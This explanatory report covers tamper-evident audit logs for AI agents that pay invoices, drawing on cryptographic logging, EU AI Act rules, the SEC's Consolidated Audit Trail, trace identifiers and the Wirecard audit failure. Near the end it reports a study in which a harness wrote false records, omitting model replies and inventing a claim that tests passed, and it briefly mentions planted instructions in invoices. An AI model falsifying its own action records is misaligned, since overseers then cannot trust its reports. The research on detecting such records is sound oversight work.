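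An outside time stamp needs no shared secret. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described such a service in 1991. The firm sends the service a hash and gets back a signed statement that the hash existed at a certain time. The service can also link its statements together, which makes them hard to backdate. If the firm has its latest hash stamped each hour, an intruder can't change anything recorded before the last stamp without creating a mismatch between the log and the stamped hash. But a dishonest firm could keep two versions of its log, have both stamped, and show one to its auditor and the other to its supplier.

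Public transparency logs are meant to expose this kind of double history. They were first widely used to check the certificates that identify websites. SCITT, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, is standardising a more general form. A firm signs a statement, such as the latest root of its agent log, and submits it to a transparency service. The service adds the statement to an append-only public log and returns a receipt, a signed proof of inclusion that anyone with the service's public key can check. A firm could still register two conflicting roots, but both would be public. The service might show different logs to different people, so readers have to compare the roots they receive for the service's log.

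The table sets these methods against the main ways to tamper with a log.

| Method | Editing and deletion | Cutting off the end | Rewriting by a later intruder | Different histories for different readers | Who must hold what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Exposed only if the editor leaves later hashes unrepaired | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed | Nobody |
| Chain or Merkle tree with an outside copy of the latest hash | Exposed, up to that hash | Exposed, up to that hash | Exposed, up to that hash | Exposed if readers compare hashes | An outsider holds the hash |
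| Forward-secure keys | Exposed for entries before the break-in | Exposed if a closing entry is compulsory | Exposed | Not exposed | An outsider holds the first key |
| Outside time stamp | Exposed, up to the last stamp | Exposed if the reader has the last stamp | Exposed, up to the last stamp | Not exposed | The service holds the signing key, and an outsider keeps the stamps |
| Transparency log | Exposed, up to the last registered root | Exposed, up to the last registered root | Exposed, up to the last registered root | Exposed if readers look for conflicting roots | The log's operator holds the signing key, and readers keep receipts and roots |

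### Two designs for agents, and their costs

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines several of these methods to record agents' tool calls. Each entry has eight fields: what the model proposed, which policy checks ran, who approved, what the software executed, what changed, what the agent had read, which code was running, and who delegated the task. The recorder chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree over every hundred, and posts a 32-byte value derived from each tree's root to a public blockchain, which serves as the outside copy.

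In tests on artificial workloads of 10,000 entries, a plain log took a median of 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per entry, and the full recorder took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. The paper's abstract presents the larger figures as the overhead, but the recorder adds only about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per entry. Roughly one entry in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to seal a batch and sign a blockchain transaction. Either delay is small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a payment service.

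Posting the values for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated these costs by measuring the computing charge on a test network and converting it to dollars at assumed prices. Posting in larger batches costs less but leaves more of the latest entries unprotected. If an agent makes one entry per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of entries unprotected, and a batch of 1,000 leaves up to about 17 minutes.

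They also tampered with a log at ten positions. With the hash chain alone, their checker caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only the change to the final entry each time. They evidently did not recompute the later hashes after each change, since doing so would have hidden every change from the chain check. With the Merkle trees, the checker caught every edit and deletion because it compared each entry with the hash committed when its batch was sealed. It detected a second version of the log only when it could compare that version with the values on the blockchain.

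Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test the recorder against signed digests or a time-stamping service, so the results don't show that a blockchain is worth the trouble. They consider a hash chain on WORM storage sufficient for internal audits. A transparency log or time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler where two companies have already agreed on an auditor. Ana's firm could name such a service in its existing contract with the plugin's owner. A public blockchain makes more sense between companies that never agreed on anyone to trust.

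*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a common log format rather than a complete system. Its August 2026 revision adds rules about when to write an entry and who should write it. For AI systems that EU law classifies as high-risk, the harness or other recorder must write an entry before any action that moves money and should write another afterwards. If the recorder crashed halfway through paying invoice 7731, the first entry would remain as evidence that it had authorised the payment.

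At higher levels of trust, something other than the agent, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, should write the log and sign it with its own key. IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft, also keeps the key from the agent and has the platform that operates the log sign the entries. Both arrangements prevent an agent from forging entries. But in Ana's case, the firm might run both the agent and the gateway, and the supplier would then still have to trust the firm.

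The signatures in Sharif's format are optional, and an ordinary signing key doesn't protect old entries from an intruder who steals it. He therefore recommends storing a hash of each finished session in a separate append-only system. He estimates that chaining and signing take about 2 milliseconds per entry, and an outside time stamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. A busy agent that wrote 10,000 entries a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes in a year. He says the timings are for ordinary hardware but doesn't describe the tests, so they are best read as rough estimates.

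### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for systems it classifies as high-risk, a category that includes many uses in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs. The sixth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers a similar duty. Both duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls.

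| Rule | Who keeps the records | Minimum period | Protection against tampering | Named person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4(f) | US brokerage firms | Three or six years for most records | WORM storage or a full trail of changes | Whoever created, changed or deleted the record, if applicable |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Nobody, because it concerns the system's design | None | None required | Only people who verify results from certain biometric systems |
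| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Six months | None required | None |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer | Six months | None required | None |

The biometric exception covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Even for these systems, the log must name the people who checked a match but need not name the person who requested the search. A provider could therefore comply with Article 12 using an ordinary editable log with no user field. Another paragraph of Article 19, which DATUREX includes in *Automatically generated logs*, requires banks and other regulated financial institutions to keep the logs with their financial records, so stricter financial rules may apply to those logs.

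The EU postponed these duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to an online edition of the Act, *Article 12* will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery.

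Sharif revised his draft after the postponement, but it still gives August 2026 as the starting date. He also says Article 12 requires following recognised standards, which it doesn't. The draft's compliance checklist is therefore not a reliable guide to the law.

An agent that only pays a company's invoices probably isn't high-risk, so Ana's firm may have no logging duty under these articles. Firms that do have this duty may meet it but struggle to prove it. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy association IAPP, most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but many can't show that the policies cover the specific AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

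### Erasing a name from a permanent log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. The log for invoice 7731 contains Ana's name, and perhaps the bank details of a supplier who is a sole trader. Exceptions include records that the law requires a firm to keep and data it needs for legal claims, so a firm can often refuse an erasure request while a retention period is running. After that, it may have to delete the data, even though the log is designed to reveal deletions.

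The usual answer is to put only a hash in the permanent log and keep the content in a separate store, where the firm can delete it. Sharif's format does this throughout. A tool-call entry contains a hash of the arguments, so an auditor with only the log could see that the agent called the payment tool but not that the amount was 4,800 euros. The auditor would also need the content store, and the firm has to protect both.

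A hash can also reveal the original text if that text is short or predictable. Someone who knows the invoice number and the format of the call can hash every likely amount until one matches. This may recover the original data even though, as Sharif writes, nobody can reverse a hash. The firm could prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it, and erasing that value together with the content. Sharif seems to recognise part of the problem, since he also tells firms to look for personal data in their logs "even in hashed form".

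When a firm has to erase an entry, it puts what Sharif calls a tombstone in its place. The tombstone keeps the entry's identifier, time and original hash, and gives the reason for the deletion. Later entries still link to the original hash, so the rest of the chain can still be checked. But the tombstone has no required field for the person who ordered the deletion. An insider could remove an awkward payment, cite privacy law, and leave a chain that passes the check. The SEC's audit-trail option guards against this better, because it requires the identity of whoever deleted a record, if applicable, and enough information to recreate it. Keeping enough to recreate the record would defeat the purpose of a privacy deletion, but a firm could at least add the deletion request and the identity of the person who ordered it to each tombstone.

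Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each entry under its own key. A firm can give an auditor investigating three entries only those three keys, so the auditor cannot read the others. In principle, the firm can also erase an entry by destroying its key, even if encrypted copies survive in backups.

In their design, however, each entry's key is derived from a batch key, so anyone with the batch key can regenerate it. They acknowledge that the firm must destroy or replace the batch key too. The batch key is itself derived from a master secret, so a firm that keeps that secret can regenerate all the keys. Giving each entry an independent random key would avoid this, but the firm would have many more keys to store. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. They say compliance depends partly on whether the remaining details can still be linked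 to a person.

Erasing a person's name can also defeat the purpose of the audit trail. If the firm logs Ana as "employee 212" and keeps her name in a separate list, it can delete her line from the list and leave the log intact. Afterwards, nobody can tell from the log who asked for the payment. The firm should therefore decide how long it may need to know who asked before it sets a deletion date.

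### When the sealed entry is false

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder protects the integrity of the entries it receives but can't guarantee that every action reaches it. If an agent calls the payment service without going through the recorder, the log will have no entry for that call. Once an intruder controls the computer, new entries may be false when they are written, and the recorder will still chain and anchor them.

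They suggest, as future work, running the recorder in protected hardware that lets outsiders verify which version of the code is running. This would make it harder for a firm to switch the recorder off or replace it with one that falsifies records.

A recorder that works correctly can also log a false statement, since hashes and signatures reveal only later changes. If the invoicing plugin pays the wrong supplier and replies "executed, supplier paid", the harness logs the reply as it arrived, and the entry passes every check. To find the mistake, an investigator would have to compare the entry with the payment service's record of where the money went.

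## Linking records kept by different companies

To compare the harness log with the payment service's record, an investigator first has to find the right line in the payment service's log. That log may list thousands of transfers for that morning, none with Ana's name or the invoice number. Stock market regulators in the United States have had the same difficulty for decades, because one order can pass through several brokers and exchanges, each with its own numbering.

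### From blue sheets to one audit trail

The SEC and the exchanges used to send brokers questionnaires on blue paper about their trades. An electronic version, still known as the blue sheets, followed in the late 1980s and remains in use. It covers only completed trades, so it is little help against spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and then cancels them. Some markets later built their own audit trails, but according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), combining these sources was slow and prone to error. An analyst can reliably link two sets of records only if they share an identifying field specific enough to pick out one order.

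In 2012 the SEC required the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), and in July 2024 they reported that it was fully in place. Brokers and exchanges must report to it whenever they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order in US shares or listed options.

### One order, three firms

Suppose a customer orders 500 shares through broker A. Broker A passes the order to broker B, which sends it to an exchange, and the exchange matches it with a seller. The reports would look like this, with invented and much shortened identifiers:

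| Reporter | Events reported | Own order number | Number received | Number passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Received the customer's order, sent it to B | A-17 | none | R-903 |
| Broker B | Received an order from A, sent it to the exchange | B-52 | R-903 | R-448 |
| Exchange | Received an order from B, executed it | X-8 | R-448 | none |

A FINRA subsidiary called FINRA CAT runs the central database and joins the reports.

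1. It links A-17 to R-903, using broker A's report alone.
2. It finds R-903 again in broker B's report, which leads to B-52 and then to R-448.
3. It finds R-448 in the exchange's report, which leads to X-8 and the execution.
4. It gives all these events a single new number, the CAT-Order-ID.

The SEC calls this a "daisy chain approach". No firm has to know the whole path. The exchange needs to report only the number it received from broker B, even if it has never heard of broker A.

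If broker B mistypes R-903 as R-930, the two brokers' reports no longer match. Broker A has reported sending an order that no firm appears to have received, and broker B has reported receiving one that no firm appears to have sent. The processor can detect the mismatch because both sides have to report the handover, but it can't identify which firm made the mistake.

### How often the links fail

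CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026), published in March, gives error rates for 19 trading days, first as they stood the day after the trade and again at 8 a.m. on the fifth day, when the data are ready for regulators. On 5 March, the initial error rate for share orders was 0.0055% for links within a firm and 0.0888% for links on orders received from another firm. If these are percentages of all such links, about one in 18,000 failed within a firm and one in 1,100 between firms.

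The update doesn't define its columns, but "Interfirm received" presumably covers cases like broker B's, where a firm reports receiving an order from another firm and the processor can't find the sender's matching report. The column for orders sent to another firm had a lower initial rate that day, 0.0141%.

The ratio of 16 to 1 on 5 March is not typical of every day, as this selection shows.

| Trading day, 2026 | Within a firm, initial | Received from another firm, initial | Ratio | Received from another firm, fifth day |
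|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 0.0038% | 1.1081% | 292 | 0.0203% |
| 24 February | 0.0054% | 0.0290% | 5 | 0.0277% |
| 5 March | 0.0055% | 0.0888% | 16 | 0.0862% |
| 12 March | 0.0250% | 0.0927% | 4 | 0.0875% |

The rate for orders received from another firm was higher on all 19 days, with a median ratio of about 12. The very high ratio on 17 February probably came from late reports, since about 0.8% of that day's records were late. If broker A reports late, broker B's report refers to an order the processor hasn't received yet, and the link forms once A's report arrives. By the fifth day, the ratios for the 19 days ranged only from about 4 to 17.

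Corrections didn't always work. For options orders received from another firm on 20 February, the error rate was initially 1.14% and was still 1.11% on the fifth day. For 2 March, the rate started higher, at 1.76%, but fell to 0.02% by the fifth day.

Even where the law requires both companies to report, links between their records fail more often than links within one company's records, though still rarely. The processor publishes a monthly report card for each broker, which gives brokers a reason to fix recurring faults.

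The update lists daily totals of 53 to 107 billion records for shares and 24 to 29 billion for options, so even a low error rate leaves many broken records. It lists 36 million errors in share records on 5 March alone. That is more than its overall error rate implies, so the count and the rate probably measure different things.

### Following a customer without a name

The CAT originally collected customers' names as well as their orders. The SEC considered this important for quickly identifying the people behind suspicious trades, but it put the personal details of a great many investors in one system. In 2020 the SEC dropped social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers, and in February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for most American individuals. In January 2026, the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026)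 extended the 2025 change to foreigners and companies and required the operators to delete the details they already held.

Regulators can still follow one customer's orders across brokers, because each customer has a unique, anonymous identifier called a CCID that is the same whichever broker they use. The broker converts the customer's social security or taxpayer number into another value and sends only that value to the CAT. A separate part of the CAT then converts that value into the CCID, which the broker never sees.

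To learn the customer's name, a regulator looks up the account identifier that the broker reported with the orders and asks that broker who the customer is. The regulator can also request blue sheets, which can supply a name, address and taxpayer number. The January order therefore removed a central store of names that a thief could steal, but the brokers still have the names. Identifying a customer now takes an extra step, and the regulator depends on the broker's records and its answer.

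Similarly, Ana's firm could send a code such as "employee 212" with each of her payments, so the payment service could group them without knowing who she was. This would make it easier to spot a run of odd payments by one employee.

### What the CAT costs, and the SEC's 2026 review

When the SEC approved the plan for the CAT in 2016, it expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year and process 58 billion records a day. The exchanges and FINRA initially budgeted over $248 million for 2025 and, after several rounds of cost cutting, about $156 million for 2026. The SEC attributes part of the overrun to trading volume. The CAT received 154 trillion records in 2024, or about 610 billion per trading day. The daily totals in the March update are much smaller, probably because they leave out most of what the exchanges report. At the 2024 volume, the 2026 budget comes to about one dollar per million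 records.

The SEC began a full review of the CAT in April 2026. It asked whether regulators need the system at all, whether other records could replace parts of it, whether it properly balances privacy against regulatory need, and who should run and pay for it. Brokers pay much of the cost but have no vote on the committee that governs the system. FINRA has complained that four groups of affiliated exchanges control 21 of the 27 votes. The current funding rules stop the CAT's operators from billing brokers after March 2028.

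In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, blames poor governance for the CAT's "significant cost overruns" and says the SEC should pay for the system from its own budget. SIFMA has also long pressed the SEC on privacy and data risks.

The argument over the anonymous customer identifier shows how privacy and cost can conflict. With the names gone, the Financial Information Forum, another industry group, suggested that the SEC might be able to abolish the customer database altogether. It said database-related costs were about $35.5 million in the 2025 budget, compared with the roughly $12 million that removing the names would save. The New York Stock Exchange, writing for a group of exchanges, replied that the exchanges need the identifiers to do their regulatory work. It argued that dropping them would raise costs because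 regulators would send brokers more blue sheet requests. This seems right as far as it goes, because a regulator who can't group one customer's orders has to ask many brokers about many accounts. But the exchanges accepted that a cheaper way of producing the identifiers could eventually replace the database.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) (Newsfile, 2026). The SEC would own and run the system in place of 29 exchanges and associations, and Congress would fund it (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). Firms would report substantially the same data as now. SIFMA (2026) supports the proposal, which is open for comment until 25 January 2027.

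The change would relieve brokers of the fees, but the CAT would then depend on the SEC's annual budget. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, had already said in August that the agency would have to assess whether it had the resources (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). Privacy campaigners may also object to a government agency owning a record of everyone's orders, even without names.

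### Trace identifiers for software

Software engineers use a similar daisy chain to follow a request through dozens of programs. They give the request a trace identifier, which each program copies into its log and passes on. The usual format is Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It puts a 32-digit trace identifier in the header of each web request, followed by a 16-digit identifier for the step that sent it. The trace identifier stays the same throughout while the step identifier changes each time, so an engineer can rebuild the order of events.

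Trace Context was made for finding slow or faulty programs, and two of its features suit that purpose better than they suit an audit. Many systems keep only a sample of their traces, so a request can carry a flag showing whether the caller recorded it. A service at the entrance to a company's network may also discard an incoming identifier and start a new one to guard against abuse by outsiders, which could break the trace where it passes from one company to another.

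The trace also lacks information about authority. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose adding the identity of whoever is acting, the party they act for, and the permissions in force. This September revision of their May draft keeps the separate user, agent and service records.

In their example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault or whom to ask for a refund.

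The draft has four types of record.

| Record type | What it covers | Example for invoice 7731 |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, model responses, approvals and refusals | Ana asks the agent to pay the invoice |
| Delegation | One party giving authority to another, with its limits | The agent authorises the plugin to pay invoices for Ana |
| Authorization transition | A change in what someone is permitted to do | A second signature allows a payment above 1,000 euros |
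| Action | A call to a tool or service, recorded where it takes effect | The payment service sends 4,800 euros |

All four records contain the trace identifier and a reference to an earlier event. An investigator could follow these references back from the payment to Ana's request and replay the permission changes to see what the agent was allowed to do at 10:02 that morning.

The design by Kühlewind and Birkholz has no equivalent of FINRA CAT to collect records and match them as they come in, so linking depends on every company using the shared identifiers consistently. They acknowledge that the design can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among all the companies.

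The proposal is at an early stage. Its field names are placeholders, and its sample token has the agent as its subject, although the text makes the user the subject of every token issued for a task. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the Internet Engineering Task Force for a meeting to form a working group, arguing that existing logs and tracing systems lack a common way to link intent, authority and action across organisations. The request was declined on 6 July 2026, so the draft remains a proposal by individuals.

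A shared identifier also reduces privacy. Any company that receives it can see that a larger task exists and link the requests that belong to that task. If the full chain of actors is included, the company also learns who took part earlier. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque code when a request leaves an organisation, much as the CAT replaces a customer's name with a CCID. The investigator would then need help from whoever can decode it.

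### Joining the three logs for invoice 7731

Suppose the harness gives Ana's request the trace identifier 9c41 (shortened here), and the plugin and the payment service both record it and pass it on. In this version, the plugin looks up the supplier's account itself.

| Log | Time | Trace | Step | Previous step | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 10:02:05 | 9c41 | h1 | none | Ana asks for payment of invoice 7731 |
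| Harness | 10:02:11 | 9c41 | h2 | h1 | Call to plugin: invoice 7731, 4,800 euros |
| Plugin | 10:02:12 | 9c41 | p1 | h2 | Supplier lookup returns account ending 3306 |
| Plugin | 10:02:13 | 9c41 | p2 | p1 | Payment request: 4,800 euros to account ending 3306 |
| Payment service | 10:02:14 | 9c41 | s1 | p2 | 4,800 euros sent to account ending 3306 |

An investigator who has all three logs can search them for 9c41 and order the five entries by step number, even if the companies' clocks are out of sync. The joined record shows that the wrong account number came from the plugin's lookup. No single log contains the whole path from Ana's request to that account.

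But a trace identifier does not prove that the entry belongs to the task. The plugin could attach 9c41 to another customer's payment by mistake, or its owner could do so deliberately. The investigator should also check that the amounts and invoice numbers agree.

### When the plugin drops the identifier

Suppose the plugin neither records 9c41 nor passes it on, and the investigator has only the harness and payment logs. The harness entries still link Ana's request to the call. The payment service has an entry for 4,800 euros at 10:02:14, but the only identifier in it is the plugin's shared credential, so the investigator has to search for the payment by amount and approximate time.

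Matching records by time and amount is less reliable when many payments have the same amount at about the same time. The expected number of false matches is the number of payments the plugin makes in the time window multiplied by the share that have the same amount. If the plugin makes 100 payments a minute and one in 500 is for exactly 4,800 euros, a one-minute window contains 0.2 false matches on average. If payments arrive independently, the chance of at least one false match is about 18%.

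If the plugin sends requests in hourly batches, the window grows to an hour and the expected number of false matches rises to 12. False matches are much rarer when the amount is unusual. If the invoice were for 4,812.37 euros, and only one payment in 100,000 had that amount, the one-hour window would contain 0.06 false matches on average.

Accurate clocks also help because they allow a narrower window. The CAT requires brokers' clocks for time-stamping electronic orders to stay within 50 milliseconds of official time, but Ana's firm and the payment service have not agreed on such a limit.

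The plugin could also change the amount by deducting a fee, converting the currency, or combining five invoices from one supplier into a single transfer. Brokers combine orders too, and the CAT can't always trace the result. In its March update, CAT NMS Plan scheduled new codes for June 2026 that let brokers report options orders when their systems don't link a customer's order to the firm's order that represents it. These codes at least let a regulator tell a known gap from a mistake. A plugin that combines payments could mark them the same way.

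Even a unique match between the two logs doesn't show what the plugin did. The investigator can see that the harness sent no account number and that the payment service received one, so the number was added somewhere between them, but the logs can't show how.

The firm can reduce its dependence on the plugin's log by having the plugin return the payment service's reference number. The harness would log this number so that the investigator could find the payment directly. Euro credit transfers also have a field of up to 35 characters for the payer's own reference, which the banks pass on with the payment. A 32-digit trace identifier would fit in this field. Neither method requires a new standard, but both still depend on the plugin copying a number correctly.

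### What the CAT has and plugins lack

The CAT's identifiers work because of the rules around them. The table compares those rules with the situation of a plugin like the one Ana's agent uses.

| Condition | Stock orders in the CAT | Payments through a plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | Every broker and exchange that handles the order must report | No general duty; a contract can create one |
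| Shared format | Detailed specifications for every event | A standard for trace identifiers, but only drafts for the audit records |
| Central matcher | FINRA CAT links the reports every day | None across companies; an investigator joins the logs afterwards |
| Error correction with deadlines | Brokers get error reports, and regulators get corrected data on the fifth day | None; a broken link may go unnoticed until there is a dispute |

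Plugins are closest to having a shared format, since any two companies can start using Trace Context now, and furthest from having a central matcher. The transparency logs described earlier can prove that a record existed, but they don't check whether the plugin's record agrees with the payment service's. Without that check, a firm might not discover that its plugin had stopped passing on identifiers until it needed one months later, when nobody could restore the missing links.

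Compulsory reporting may not need a new law. The SEC's rule for the CAT works partly by requiring the exchanges and FINRA to make their members report. A payment service has similar power over plugins, because a plugin can't send money without connecting to one. The service could reject any request that lacks a trace identifier and, for each request it accepts, return a receipt with the same identifier for the plugin to pass back to the harness. If no receipt arrived within a minute, the harness could alert the firm while the plugin's owner still had its logs.

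## Checking the agent's record against a second one

A shared identifier lets an investigator match two logs' entries for the same payment, but the entries may still conflict. Accountants look for conflicts by reconciliation, which means they compare two separately kept records of the same events and try to explain every difference. A bookkeeper who reconciles the firm's cash book with its bank statement expects some differences, such as a cheque that a supplier hasn't cashed yet, and worries about those that have no explanation.

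### Trading logs and bank confirmations

Article 17 of the EU's RTS 6 rules, *Post-trade controls*, requires firms that trade by algorithm to reconcile their own electronic trading logs with information from their trading venues, brokers, clearing members (the firms that settle their trades) and other business partners. The comparison covers outstanding orders and exposure to losses, and firms must make it in real time where the partners supply the information in real time. If a post-trade control is triggered, the firm must act, for example by adjusting the algorithm or shutting it down.

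The equivalent for Ana's firm would be to compare the harness log with the payment service's records within minutes, and to pause the purchasing agent if it found an unexplained difference. A monthly comparison would find the same error, but by then the agent could have repeated it many times.

Auditors use a slower check called confirmation. For example, they ask a bank whether a company really has the cash in its accounts. The US rules are in *AS 2310* (2023), a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. It applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. For cash that a third party holds, the auditor should either obtain a confirmation or look directly at the third party's information.

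Much of the standard concerns how the auditor and the bank communicate. The auditor should choose what to confirm, send the request and receive the reply, so that the company cannot intercept or alter either message. A reply from an address other than the one the auditor wrote to is a warning sign. If the bank replies to the company instead, the auditor should ask the bank to reply directly, and should treat the request as unanswered if it does not. Another firm may carry the messages electronically, but not if the company could override that firm's controls.

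PCAOB also discusses blank forms, on which the bank fills in the balance. These may give better evidence than forms that list a balance for the bank to confirm, but fewer banks may respond.

### Wirecard's missing 1.9 billion euros

Wirecard, a German payments company, was worth 24.6 billion euros when it joined Germany's main share index in September 2018, according to Fortune (2020). It collapsed in June 2020, after its auditor, EY, failed to confirm 1.9 billion euros that Wirecard claimed to have in Asian banks.

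The Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that EY went several years without checking directly with the Singapore bank OCBC. According to the retelling of that report in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing* (Kahn, 2020), EY relied between 2016 and 2018 on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and from a trustee that supposedly held the money. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account (an account in which one party holds money for others) at the bank.

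*Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (Singapore Police Force, 2026) describes 13 letters that a director of the trustee, the accounting firm Citadelle, issued between March 2016 and April 2018. The letters falsely stated that Citadelle held over 1.1 billion euros for Wirecard. In January 2026 a court sentenced the director to ten years in prison and a businessman who had instigated five of the letters to six and a half. Both said they would appeal. The Singapore Police Force (2024) reported that the director of another Singapore company had earlier admitted signing seven balance letters without checking the company's bank account.

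In 2019 Wirecard said the money had moved to the Philippines, and EY saw statements from accounts there. The two Philippine banks eventually told EY that the statements were spurious. A Munich court is due to give its verdict on Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two co-defendants on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). EY's German arm has already been fined 500,000 euros and banned from certain audits for two years, according to The Independent's *EY fined over audits of failed German payments firm Wirecard* (2023).

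EY has argued that even very robust procedures may not uncover a fraud this elaborate. That is fair when the fraud has an accomplice inside the bank, but less convincing for the years when the money was supposedly at OCBC, because a letter to the right department there would probably have uncovered it.

The right department can be hard to find, though. Brian Fox, a former auditor, admitted to Kahn that he never used to check the bank addresses his clients gave him. At Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in 2003, the address for one confirmation request belonged to the company's own lawyer. Fox later founded an electronic network that connects auditors to verified bank staff, which helped expose a $215 million fraud at the broker Peregrine. He has a product to sell, but regulators have found the same weakness. The Federal Register (2023) notice of the new US standard mentions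 enforcement actions against auditors who lost control of the confirmation process.

Ana's plugin is in much the same position as Wirecard's trustee. When it replies "executed", the firm has an intermediary's word about money that another company handled. To confirm the payment, the firm should ask the payment service, using contact details that didn't come from the plugin. A "check your payment here" link in the plugin's reply could mislead the firm as the Parmalat address did. Like the blank form, the request should ask the service to supply the amount it paid and the account it paid into, so that the answer reveals the wrong account. If the firm instead asks, "Did you pay 4,800 euros for invoice 7731?", the service can honestly answer "yes" without revealing the mistake.

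### Sixteen frameworks with one writer

A confirmation is useful because someone outside the company wrote it. In the study *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues asked whether agents' records have any comparable support. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct doesn't prove what it did.

None of the sixteen agent frameworks examined, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen have nothing of the kind. The other three keep an append-only log, but the framework writes the log itself and, in one case, also computes its checksum.

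A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second company agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. Human annotators rechecked other parts of the audit but not this one. The frameworks' code is public, though, so anyone who thinks a framework deserves a better verdict can point to the relevant file. The audit didn't cover products with closed code, such as Claude Code.

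Dai and colleagues next tested whether a hash chain would help. They added one to the record kept by aider, a harness for writing code, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement the model never wrote, saying that the agent had rerun all the tests and that they had passed. The chain verified on all 28 runs because nobody had changed the record after aider wrote it.

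Records can be wrong without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply, prompts the model to send a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the saved records omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, with gaps in 19 runs.

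SWE-agent had blocked most of these calls, and the blocked calls changed nothing. An auditor would still want to know about them. If Ana's agent tried to pay three invoices at once and the harness stopped it, no money would move, but the attempt could be the first sign that somebody had planted an instruction in an invoice.

Of 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. Each of the 33 looked complete and orderly, so a reader couldn't have identified them.

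### How well readers spot a false record

Dai and colleagues then tested whether careful reading could make up for the lack of a second writer. Five harnesses worked on fourteen coding tasks, eight based on real production incidents and six on known bugs in public software. Three language models read the records and tried to identify the fault the agent had been working on. They succeeded in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs, but none exceeded 17% when given only the final code. A harness log is therefore quite useful for finding out what went wrong, provided the log is true.

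The same models were much worse at judging whether a record was true. A script copied each of 115 records and made one change to the copy, either removing an entry, rewriting one, or adding an event that never happened. The models saw one copy at a time and had to decide whether it had been altered. Twenty people did the same task, with three of them judging each copy.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
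|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged two in five clean records. Claude did best overall, but its results would still be hard to use in practice. If a firm had 1,000 logs and someone had altered 10 of them, Claude would flag about 5 of the altered logs and about 50 of the clean ones at the same rates, so roughly nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

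The researchers made the alterations carefully, revising their script until Claude, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, could identify the altered one little better than by guessing. Careless alterations would be easier to catch, and newer models may do better than these three. But a model can only work from what is in the record, which may contain no sign of a careful omission.

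The models also overstated how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and label them as either the agent's own words or something with other support. Claude labelled 87% of its quotations as having other support, but a mechanical check found it for 69%. For Gemini, the figures were 96% and 41%. An investigator who uses a model to summarise a log should be wary when the summary describes a finding as "corroborated", because the corroboration may be the agent repeating itself.

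### A ledger outside the harness

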